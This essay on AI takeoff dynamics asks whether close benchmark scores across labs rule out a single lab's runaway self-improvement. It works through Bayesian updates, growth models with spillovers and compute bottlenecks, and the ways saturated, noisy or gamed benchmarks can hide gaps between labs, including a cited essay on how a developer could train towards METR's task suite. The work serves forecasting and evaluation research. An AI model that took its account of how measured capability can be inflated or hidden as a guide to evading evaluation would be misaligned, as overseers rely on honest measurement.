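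The reply has a drawback, because a theory that allows any pattern before the threshold can't gain support from a pattern seen then. Suppose that, under both this theory and the view that no takeoff is coming, there is an 80% chance that the labs are close now and a 20% chance that one is far ahead. Then neither seeing the labs close nor seeing one far ahead would change the odds between the two views. Anyone who saw GPT-4's year at the top as an early sign of a runaway leader can't consistently say now that close scores are irrelevant.

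The counter-reply is correct, but it doesn't make fast takeoff less likely than it was before anyone looked at the scores. It means that the case for fast takeoff has to rest on something else, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up research or arguments about how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Proponents also need to say where the threshold is, because "AI can do AI research" could mean that AI writes the code, runs the experiments or chooses which experiments are worth running. If they switch to the next meaning each time AI masters one, no evidence could count against their theory.

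Yudkowsky did take some risks of this kind by listing several paths that AI might follow and saying how well each fitted his views. In one, programmers push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while the AI contributes little to its own improvement. He thought this possible but unlikely, and wrote that it would count against him "to some degree". Language models have followed roughly that path for most of their history, so this should count somewhat against his views. He has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. But this evidence is about how smoothly AI approaches human ability, and would be the same if only one lab existed.

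He also described a path he thought shouldn't happen at all, in which people push an AI past the level of a very clever human to mildly superhuman, and it keeps improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. If AI becomes better than the best human researchers at AI research and progress continues at its old pace, his theory will have failed by his own account, no matter how many labs have similar capabilities at the time.

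### Four hypotheses about the present

Most of these theories describe the whole course of a takeoff, but to interpret similar scores we need hypotheses about what is happening at the labs now. In the four hypotheses below, "strong" feedback means that AI improves AI research enough to sustain an acceleration.

- Weak feedback: AI speeds up AI research, but the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Naam's position is close to this.
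- Late threshold: strong feedback will begin only once AI can do most AI research, and no lab has got there. A defender of Yudkowsky or Bostrom would probably choose this one.
- Shared acceleration: strong feedback is under way, and several labs are speeding up together. Hanson's idea of growth across the whole sector is the nearest match.
- Single-lab runaway: strong feedback is under way at one lab, and the gains stay there. This is UberTool, and it is the hypothesis that Sacks's evidence addresses.

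The late-threshold hypothesis doesn't predict how many labs will take part in takeoff once AI reaches the threshold. It is compatible with both Yudkowsky's scenario of a single winner and a race among five companies.

Suppose someone gives each of the four hypotheses a 25% chance, then learns that the labs' best models are clustering, meaning that they score close together. To update, they need to know how probable clustering is under each hypothesis. The figures below are illustrative guesses.

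Weak feedback gets 0.8, because labs with similar methods and money would usually stay close, though one might get lucky. Late threshold also gets 0.8, because a lab's situation before the threshold is much the same under both hypotheses. Shared acceleration gets 0.7, because faster progress could widen some gaps between labs even if every lab benefits. Single-lab runaway gets 0.1, to allow for the chance that the runaway has only just begun or the tests miss it.

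Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of clustering gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.175 and 0.025. These add up to 0.6, and dividing each of them by 0.6 gives the new probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of clustering | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feedback | 25% | 0.8 | 33% |
| Late threshold | 25% | 0.8 | 33% |
| Shared acceleration | 25% | 0.7 | 29% |
| Single-lab runaway | 25% | 0.1 | 4% |

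Sacks was right that clustering is strong evidence against a single-lab runaway. It lowers the odds of one from 1:3 to 1:23. But it barely helps distinguish between the other three hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1 between weak feedback and late threshold, and 8/7 between weak feedback and shared acceleration.

The evidence therefore matters more to whether strong feedback has already begun than to whether it will happen at all. The probability that it is already under way somewhere falls from 50% to 33%, entirely because the runaway has become so unlikely. The probability that it is either under way or still to come falls only from 75% to 67%. Sacks needed a large fall in this second probability to declare the forecasts of rapid takeoff wrong.

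A critic on Sacks's side would probably dispute the 0.7 chance of clustering under shared acceleration. As Bostrom's cyclists illustrate, a small head start can become a large gap in capability when everyone is accelerating, even if no lab keeps any secrets. If the chance were only 0.2, shared acceleration would end up at 11% and the runaway at 5%, while weak feedback and late threshold would rise to 42% each. Clustering would then be fairly good evidence that no strong feedback was under way yet, but it would still not favour weak feedback over a late threshold.

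A critic on the other side would say that 0.1 is too low for the single-lab runaway, because easy tests or an unreleased model could hide one lab's lead. Using 0.5 instead would raise the probability of a single-lab runaway to 18%, more than four times the figure in the table.

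## When would self-improvement widen a lead?

The critics of those probabilities disagree about whether a lab whose AI speeds up its research would widen its lead or speed up its rivals too. A simple mathematical model helps settle this by giving the gap between two labs for any speed of progress and any amount of copying.

### One lab on its own

Take one lab with a fixed stock of chips, and let A stand for how efficient its software is. When A doubles, the lab can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI on the same chips. Let R stand for the lab's research input, the amount of skilled work that goes into improving the software. Economists who study innovation usually relate the two like this:

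growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2. Each time the software doubles, the bottom of the fraction quadruples, so the lab needs four times the research input to keep growing at the same rate. Two doublings of research input therefore support one doubling of software. In general, one doubling of research input supports λ/β doublings of software. Researchers call this ratio the returns to research, or r, which is 0.5 here.

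Now let AI do all the research. The research input is then the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, which is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. This means each doubling of research input has to yield more than one doubling of software. The software then supplies more research input than the next doubling needs, so that doubling comes sooner.

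If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes eight months, the following ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 months | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5.7 months | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |

If r is 0.5, progress fizzles out even if AI does all the research. Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion was therefore too strong. Such a machine would do so only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

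With r at 2, each doubling would take less time than the last, and the software would become infinitely good about 27 months after the start. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that this result comes from treating the feedback as continuous. A real lab has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute. If each round takes at least some minimum time, the lab can complete only finitely many rounds by any given date, so its software can't become infinitely good by then.

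### Do AI labs meet the condition?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r and adds a new one. Most of these estimates compare how fast software improved in some area with how fast research input grew there.

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
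| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI models efficiently (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant area, but the best data are for chess, where the central estimate is below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, relied mainly on the chess study and concluded that accelerating growth was plausible but the evidence was inconclusive.

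Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include academics and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, are more confident in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They rely on central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range once AI did all AI research, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

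Tadepalli doubts that a single number is enough. The model above assumes that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one, much as if enough first-year students could do the work of a great researcher. Tadepalli therefore argues that both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans slow the whole process, and if only the range of tasks grows, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work.

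The estimated returns are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments and training, which would make an explosion less likely.

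All of this concerns what would happen if AI took over the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the work. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. They also assume that r is 1, because software efficiency and research input have both been roughly tripling each year. A 4.5-point gain must then double research input, so each point must raise research input by about 15%.

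The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. By the end of that period, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, up from almost no effect at the start. That works out to a productivity gain of 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become roughly ten times as productive.

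Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest points may have had a larger effect. Their calculation supports both the weak-feedback and late-threshold hypotheses for the period up to mid-2026, but doesn't show which is right.

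### What a shortage of compute does

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and software progress doesn't produce more chips. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Suppose research output depends equally on thinking and on experiments, and that each is a poor substitute for the other. Under a common formula for this, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.5, ten times as many researchers with the same chips produce only 1.8 times as much research, and even infinitely many produce only twice as much. Further doublings of the AI workforce therefore soon add almost nothing, however high r was at first.

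Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on whether this elasticity is above or below 1. If it is above 1, the condition is still that r is greater than 1. If it is below 1, acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

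The estimates of the elasticity use records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so the more easily a lab can swap one for the other, the more it should have shifted its spending towards chips. Counting computing power directly gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. Counting how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models gave an elasticity of about zero.

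The second result would rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but the evidence for it is poor. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on compute for experiments, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments never varies in their data, even though they were trying to measure how much it matters. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and say it is unclear whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. AI that could learn more from small experiments would weaken the bottleneck.

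If compute is the bottleneck, labs with equal numbers of chips will stay close in capability even if one of them has much better AI researchers. The lab with the most chips would then be the most likely to pull ahead.

### A second lab, a few months behind

Now add a rival with the same chips and the same methods that reached each stage two months later. Its growth depends on its own software, so it stays two months behind, like the second of Bostrom's cyclists. On a capability scale, the distance between the labs is whatever the leader gained in the last two months:

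capability gap = speed × time lag

The frontier has recently risen by about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, so a lab two months behind trails by 2.5 points. If the frontier rose by 30 points a year, the same lag would mean a gap of 5 points. At 150 points a year the gap would be 25 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a year later. Chinese labs have been seven months behind on average since 2023, a lag that would mean a gap of about 9 points at the recent rate and nearly 88 at 150 points a year.

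Chan and colleagues describe a tenfold acceleration, to 150 points a year. If that speed came from software alone, the lab would have to double its efficiency every 11 days.

The gap depends on speed, so it widens only while progress is accelerating. Two labs gaining a steady 150 points a year would stay 25 points apart. So if the feedback is too weak to keep raising a lab's speed, the lab can improve itself without widening its lead.

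Real labs also get more chips every year, which helps the follower. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, a figure that comes from the AI Futures Project. Progress speeds up along the way, so the labs take 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and three months to cover the second.

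A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a rival six months behind the leader, which is only 6% of the distance when the race begins. By Gan's equations, if this rival had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing, the capability gap would grow more than sixfold, to nearly 40% of the distance, by the time the leader finished. Yet the rival would finish less than two months later. The lag in time shrinks because compute doubles every six months in this model, so the rival has more compute at each stage than the leader had at that stage.

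### Adding spillovers

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader. In reality, advances spread between labs, for example when a lab trains on a rival's outputs or hires its staff. The simplest way to include such spillovers is to let them close a fraction s of the remaining gap each year:

change in gap per year = leader's own speed − follower's own speed − s × gap

A lab's "own speed" is how fast it would improve without any help from its rival. The gap stops changing when the spillovers exactly offset the difference in own speeds, which gives:

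steady gap = (leader's own speed − follower's own speed) / s

If s is 3 a year, spillovers close about a quarter of the gap each month. Nobody has measured s, so 3 is only an example. If the leader's own speed is 30 points a year and the follower's is 15, the steady gap is 15 divided by 3, or 5 points. The leader gains 5 points in two months, so the follower is two months behind.

From outside, the two labs could look level even though the leader progresses twice as fast on its own. The follower gains 15 points a year from its own work and another 15 from spillovers, so both scores rise by 30 a year. If each lab released a model every few months, the follower would sometimes hold first place, because its newest model would be compared with one the leader had finished three or four months earlier.

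Spillover can hide only a limited difference in the labs' own speeds. If two labs stay within one point of each other at this rate of spillover, their own speeds differ by at most 3 points a year. A close result in a single month is much weaker evidence that their speeds are similar, because a faster lab that started behind must draw level with the other before overtaking it.

If the leader's own speed is 150 and the follower's is still 15, the gap settles at 45 points. That is more than the 31 points between the best models of June 2026 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was two years older. If the labs began level, the gap would reach 10 points after one month and 24 after three. Spillovers of this size can hide a moderate difference between labs, but they can't hide a strong runaway for long if the leader releases its models.

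Gan uses the same equation for spillovers and fits it to a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project. In the fit, spillovers close 10.6% of the gap each month, a rate of about 1.3 a year, and supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The table compares this spillover rate with the example above.

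| Leader's own speed | Follower's own speed | s | Steady gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 3 | 5 points | 2 months |
| 150 | 15 | 3 | 45 points | 3.6 months |
| 30 | 15 | 1.3 | 12 points | 4.6 months |
| 150 | 15 | 1.3 | 104 points | 8.3 months |

When the leader becomes five times as fast, the gap in scores grows ninefold but the time lag less than doubles. However fast the leader is, the lag can't exceed 1/s, or four months when s is 3. Estimates of how many months one lab trails another are therefore a poor way to detect a runaway, and the gap in scores is much better.

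The 81% is uncertain because it depends heavily on how far behind the follower started. A simpler version of Gan's calculation would attribute 94% of the follower's progress to spillovers if it started four months behind instead of six, and 58% if it started eight months behind. The idea behind the calculation is still useful. A follower that mostly copies slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to copy, while one that does its own research keeps going. In the example with speeds of 150 and 15, a follower 3.6 months behind would take nine months to catch a leader that stopped.

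### When the follower's AI can do research too

The 45-point gap depends on the follower continuing to improve by 15 points a year while the leader improves by 150. This is an odd assumption if the leader is fast because its AI can do research. Once the follower's AI is good enough to do the same, the follower should speed up too.

Suppose any lab speeds up from 15 points a year to 150 when its AI reaches a certain level, and the follower is 2.5 points behind when the leader gets there. Without spillovers, the follower reaches that level two months later. By then the gap has grown to 25 points, and it stays there because both labs now improve at the same rate.

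With s at 3, the follower reaches the threshold in less than four weeks. The gap peaks at about 11 points and then halves roughly every three months. The leader would accelerate alone for a few weeks before the follower did too, and six months later their scores would be close together again.

So a lab needs more than a head start to keep the gains of self-improvement to itself. Either its advances must not spread to its rivals, or those rivals must be unable to use AI researchers as well, perhaps because they have too few chips to run them.

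Labs might also reach the threshold only as a group. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number from the study of epidemics to measure how much further improvement one improvement leads to, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A small gain grows with each round of development if this number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

Suppose each of two labs has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work and gains another 0.3 from the other lab's work. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, because an advance at one lab speeds up research at the other, which then helps the first. If either lab stopped its advances from reaching the other, the number would fall to 0.8 and the acceleration would die out in both. Neither lab could pull away from its rival, because it would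 need the rival's help to keep accelerating.

Burtsev simulates one industry of secretive labs and another of open labs. In the secretive industry, the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, and the labs' capabilities gradually diverge. In the open industry, each lab's own number is below 1, but capability still goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in the secretive industry, even though Burtsev assumes the open labs put in 20% less research effort. All these inputs are invented, so the simulation shows that a shared acceleration is possible, but not how likely it is.

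Burtsev also points out that rapid progress doesn't prove that the reproduction number is above 1. A lab can speed up by buying more chips, without changing how strongly its gains feed back into later research. When the number first rises above 1, progress may look ordinary for some time. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between an improvement and its effect on later research, a small lead could grow by at most half every six months, so rivals might look close for a year or more after self-amplifying progress began.

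### What could break the model

Unequal compute is the most obvious problem. In Gan's papers, a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed at a given level of capability. If a lab has four times its rival's chips, its own speed could therefore be 30 to the rival's 15 without any feedback from AI, so a widening gap wouldn't prove that self-improvement was the cause. If the follower has more chips instead, its own speed may be higher than the leader's, and it will overtake even if the leader's AI is doing some of the research.

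The leading lab may also get more compute, because a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help train a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues note that single companies already benefit from this loop. They show that its strength adds to that of the research loop, and that the total must exceed 1 for acceleration to be self-sustaining. On their rough figures, the research loop had a strength of about 0.6 (9% divided by 15%), so revenue and customer-generated data would need to add more than about 0.4.

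Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the strength of the revenue loop, but they expect it to be slower than the research loop. It would widen a lead most if all customers moved to the best model. They say labs still depend mainly on investors. That weakens the effect, because investors can give a promising follower more money than its sales would justify.

The assumption that s stays constant is the most likely to fail during a fast takeoff. Much of what a follower learns comes from models the leader has already released, so it arrives late. If everything the follower learns arrives two months late, the steady gap grows by what the leader gains in two months. The gap between labs with own speeds of 30 and 15 then rises from 5 points to 10, and the gap at 150 and 15 rises from 45 to 70.

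The leader could also stop releasing its best models, or its AI could make advances that people at other labs couldn't follow, as Bostrom warned. In the extreme case, spillovers stop and the gap never levels off. If the leader's own work gained it 150 points a year and the follower's gained it 15, the follower would fall another 11 points behind every month, about as much as the frontier gained in nine months between 2024 and 2026.

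## How much of the clustering comes from the tests?

A lab could fall 11 points further behind the leader every month and still look close to it if the tests no longer measured the difference. This is already true of some widely quoted tests. Others are noisy enough to make a tie look like a change of leader. Labs also train their models on the kinds of problems found in well-known tests, which can bring scores together while other abilities stay far apart.

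### Tests that are too easy

Under Epoch's formula for benchmark scores, an easy test can hide most of the difference between two models. If their capabilities are 2 units apart and the slope is 1, they score 50% and 88% on a test whose difficulty equals the weaker model's capability. On a test 4 units easier, they score 98.2% and 99.8%, so the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 1.6. Researchers call a test saturated when scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates models.

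The 1.6-point gap on the easy test could also easily be luck. If each test has 100 questions, chance typically shifts the difference between the two models' scores by about 1.4 points on the easy test and 6 points on the harder one, where the 38-point gap is far too large to be luck. The easy test would need about 3,400 questions to separate the models as clearly as the harder one does with 100. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when scores are close to the maximum, because a few bad questions can decide which model comes first.

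SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, had this flaw. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A better model doesn't score higher for finding a correct solution if the tests reject it.

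Models came close to the maximum score on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, much sooner than forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and expected faster progress than most, had predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that models reached 94% by September. Under Epoch's formula, a small gain in capability raises a 94% score less than a quarter as much as it raises a 50% score.

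### Ties that look like victories

Epoch AI publishes an interval with each score on its capabilities index, giving a range of plausible values. These were the best listed models from six companies in mid-2026:

| Model | Company | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
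| Muse Spark | Meta | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |

The intervals for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are both more than 11 points wide, so the results don't justify calling either company the leader.

Every interval extends further up than down. GPT-5.5 Pro's extends 3 points below its score and 9 points above it, and 9 points is nearly eight months of progress at the recent rate. Saturation is probably part of the reason, since a model that answers almost everything correctly could be slightly or far too good for the test. GPT-4o's interval extended only 4 points above its score in November 2024, when more tests were still hard.

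Not every overlap is a tie, though. Qwen3.7-Max's interval overlaps GPT-5.5 Pro's, even though Alibaba was about seven months behind. Some of the uncertainty also seems common to all the models. Epoch fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150 but lists an interval of 147.3 to 156.3, which suggests that much of each interval reflects doubt about the scale as a whole. An error in the scale would move OpenAI's and Alibaba's scores together and leave the gap between them roughly unchanged.

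Only errors that differ from model to model create false lead changes. If these errors are typically 1.5 points, a new model that is really one point worse than the leader will still take first place about a third of the time.

Google's short lead in late 2025 shows how hard it is to interpret a single change of leader. Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 Pro by 3 points in November, and GPT-5.2 Pro retook the lead for OpenAI by 1.3 points in December. With errors of 1.5 points on each score, two equally capable models would show a lead as large as Google's 8% of the time and one as large as OpenAI's 27% of the time. Google's lead was probably real, but OpenAI's could well have been luck.

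However, noise can't make distant rivals look close. A model that was really 10 points behind would take first place about once in a million tries. Measurement error may inflate counts of lead changes, including Naam's, but only among labs whose models are already near each other, so even a false lead change is evidence that two labs are close.

### Training towards the tests

Anyone can read the questions on a public test. The owner of a private test keeps its questions secret so that developers can't train on them. If public test scores overstate what some models can do, those models should look worse on private tests.

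A 2026 study made this comparison for open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open model crossed each one. For example, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed in September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. The study used about 110 such measurements. This method avoids much of the saturation problem, because past scores on a test that is now too easy still show which model reached 80% first, and when.

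The best open models were four to six months behind the closed frontier on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and have grown since. Counting only Chinese open models gave almost the same results from July 2024 onwards.

The researchers suspect that some developers of open models fail to remove test questions from their training data or train specifically to raise test scores. Distillation could have a similar effect if the copied skills are the ones public tests reward. All of this would help less on questions the developers had never seen.

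But the public and private tests also differ in content. The public ones include school mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, while the private ones include research mathematics and long software tasks. Open models might trail further on the private tests simply because those tests require different abilities.

Several other problems could exaggerate open models' lag on private tests in particular. The owners of these tests often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and running the ARC-AGI puzzle tests on closed models exposes some of the questions to the labs that own those models. Both kinds of access would help closed models reach a threshold early.

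The data have weaknesses on public tests as well. Developers reported some of the older scores themselves, and many benchmarks lack scores for some important models. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which measurements were still usable, then overruled it in several cases, each time to include a measurement it had rejected. The first model to cross a threshold has also often been lucky, which favours closed models if more of them are tested. The data do show a four-month difference between public and private tests, but training towards tests probably does not explain all of it.

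*How to game the METR plot* illustrates how such training could work. It finds only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range of METR's time-horizon tests, most of them cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six, and each extra success would raise the success rate in that range by 17 percentage points. The organisers had published descriptions of the tasks, so a lab could train on similar contests and lengthen its measured horizon without improving much at other work. The essay doesn't show that any lab did this, and METR (2026) has since made it harder by increasing the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

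### Do the top labs gain equally from this?

The 17-benchmark study compares open models with closed ones, so it doesn't measure whether training towards tests hides a gap between, say, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such training would hide a gap only if the company that was behind gained more from it. Both companies can afford varied training data, learn from large numbers of paying customers, and want good scores. If test-focused training raises both companies' scores by the same amount, it makes each model look better than it is without changing the gap.

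Figures from inside OpenAI and Google fit this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that benchmark scores imply with those that models handle in the companies' own work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark figures were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam concludes that benchmarks wildly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, but the factors are similar for both companies. Correcting for them would change the ratio between the companies' task lengths by only about a quarter, in OpenAI's favour. This is only a rough check, because the companies may count completed tasks differently.

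Labs' test scores could also converge because the labs are all training for the same abilities. Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. Labs have deliberately pursued both, partly because a computer can check the answers. This lets labs use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success. Epoch saw no such acceleration on WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, though it had too little early data to be confident.

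This matters more for takeoff than for most uses of benchmarks. If a lab's AI were unusually good at choosing research directions, the lab might have a decisive advantage in improving its next model, even if the AI scored about the same as its rivals on programming and mathematics.

### Being right once and being right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try, or whether it succeeds at least once in several tries. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, argue that both measures show the peak of a model's ability and hide how unreliable it is. Their test, from Google, has 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped in families of four with small changes between them. For example, a model has to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colours of certain letters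 in a neon sign.

Of the 18 models tested, the top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and a whole family of prompts. The model that scored 92.4% was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

So the spread grew from 2 percentage points to 12. Some of that increase is arithmetic. A model that gets each answer right 98% of the time will get four independent answers all right 92% of the time, compared with 85% for a model that gets each one right 96% of the time. The best of the five did about as well as this calculation predicts, but the worst fell several points short, so the models seem to have some real differences in consistency that don't show up in single-try scores.

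Small differences in reliability can have large effects on long pieces of work. Suppose a research task has 50 steps and the model can't recover from an error. A model that fails 2% of steps will finish the task 36% of the time, and one that fails 4% will finish it 13% of the time. Their scores on a test of single steps would be almost equal.

There is less reason to think this test reveals a lead in AI research. Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Trouble counting mugs probably doesn't slow down a model that writes training code. Their result is a good reason to distrust close scores on single-try tests, but it isn't evidence that one lab is secretly far ahead.

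### The abilities that matter for AI research

The tests most relevant to takeoff measure whether AI can do AI research, and METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt at this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's horizon as the human working time at which a fitted curve puts the model's success rate at 50%. The model may finish a task of that length much faster than a person would.

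By early 2026, few of the test tasks were still too hard for the models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, that interval spans about 13 months of progress, so a one-year difference between two labs could go undetected. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

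METR then built longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. This makes labs harder to compare, because human performance does little to help measure the gap between two models that are both better than the humans.

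Tasks that require judgement are hard to use for a different reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A test that every model fails is as uninformative about which is best as one that every model passes. One model's evaluation designs could have been much closer to useful than another's, and the result would not show it.

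Harder tasks take more time to prepare. If METR asked two people to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work before it tested any model. Sometimes it has to rely on much less evidence. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly from one speed-optimisation task and what Anthropic had disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview.

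Even precise horizons are hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A lab with twice its rival's horizon could have a small or a large lead, depending on where the two horizons fall on the scale.

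Errors in the human times matter less for comparing labs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But that error would shift all the models' horizons in the same direction, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Research ability can be measured without a ceiling on the score. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, making them 1.8 times as fast. The models are about 5.5 points apart on Epoch's index. The pilot covered one task and two models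 from the same company, but a similar experiment with models from competing labs would give direct evidence on whether a better model lets its owner do research faster.

### How close the labs look after correction

Composite scales such as the ECI already rely less on saturated tests, and test-makers have kept producing harder ones. According to Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam to counter saturation. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes.

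Close rivals remain even on scales built to resist saturation. OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the ECI in June 2026, and in November the index's top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. Saturation can't explain that result, because a test no model passes isn't too easy. One model could still have been much closer to passing than the others.

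A composite scale also can't measure an ability that none of its tests cover, and its upper end becomes uncertain when the strongest models do well on nearly all of them. Harder tests don't always show a close race. In November, for example, Anthropic had a large lead on Arena's coding index.

Open and Chinese models looked four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, so an observer who relied on public tests could have missed nearly half of the lag. The longer lag is still a matter of months, which is within the range Bostrom considered normal for competing projects.

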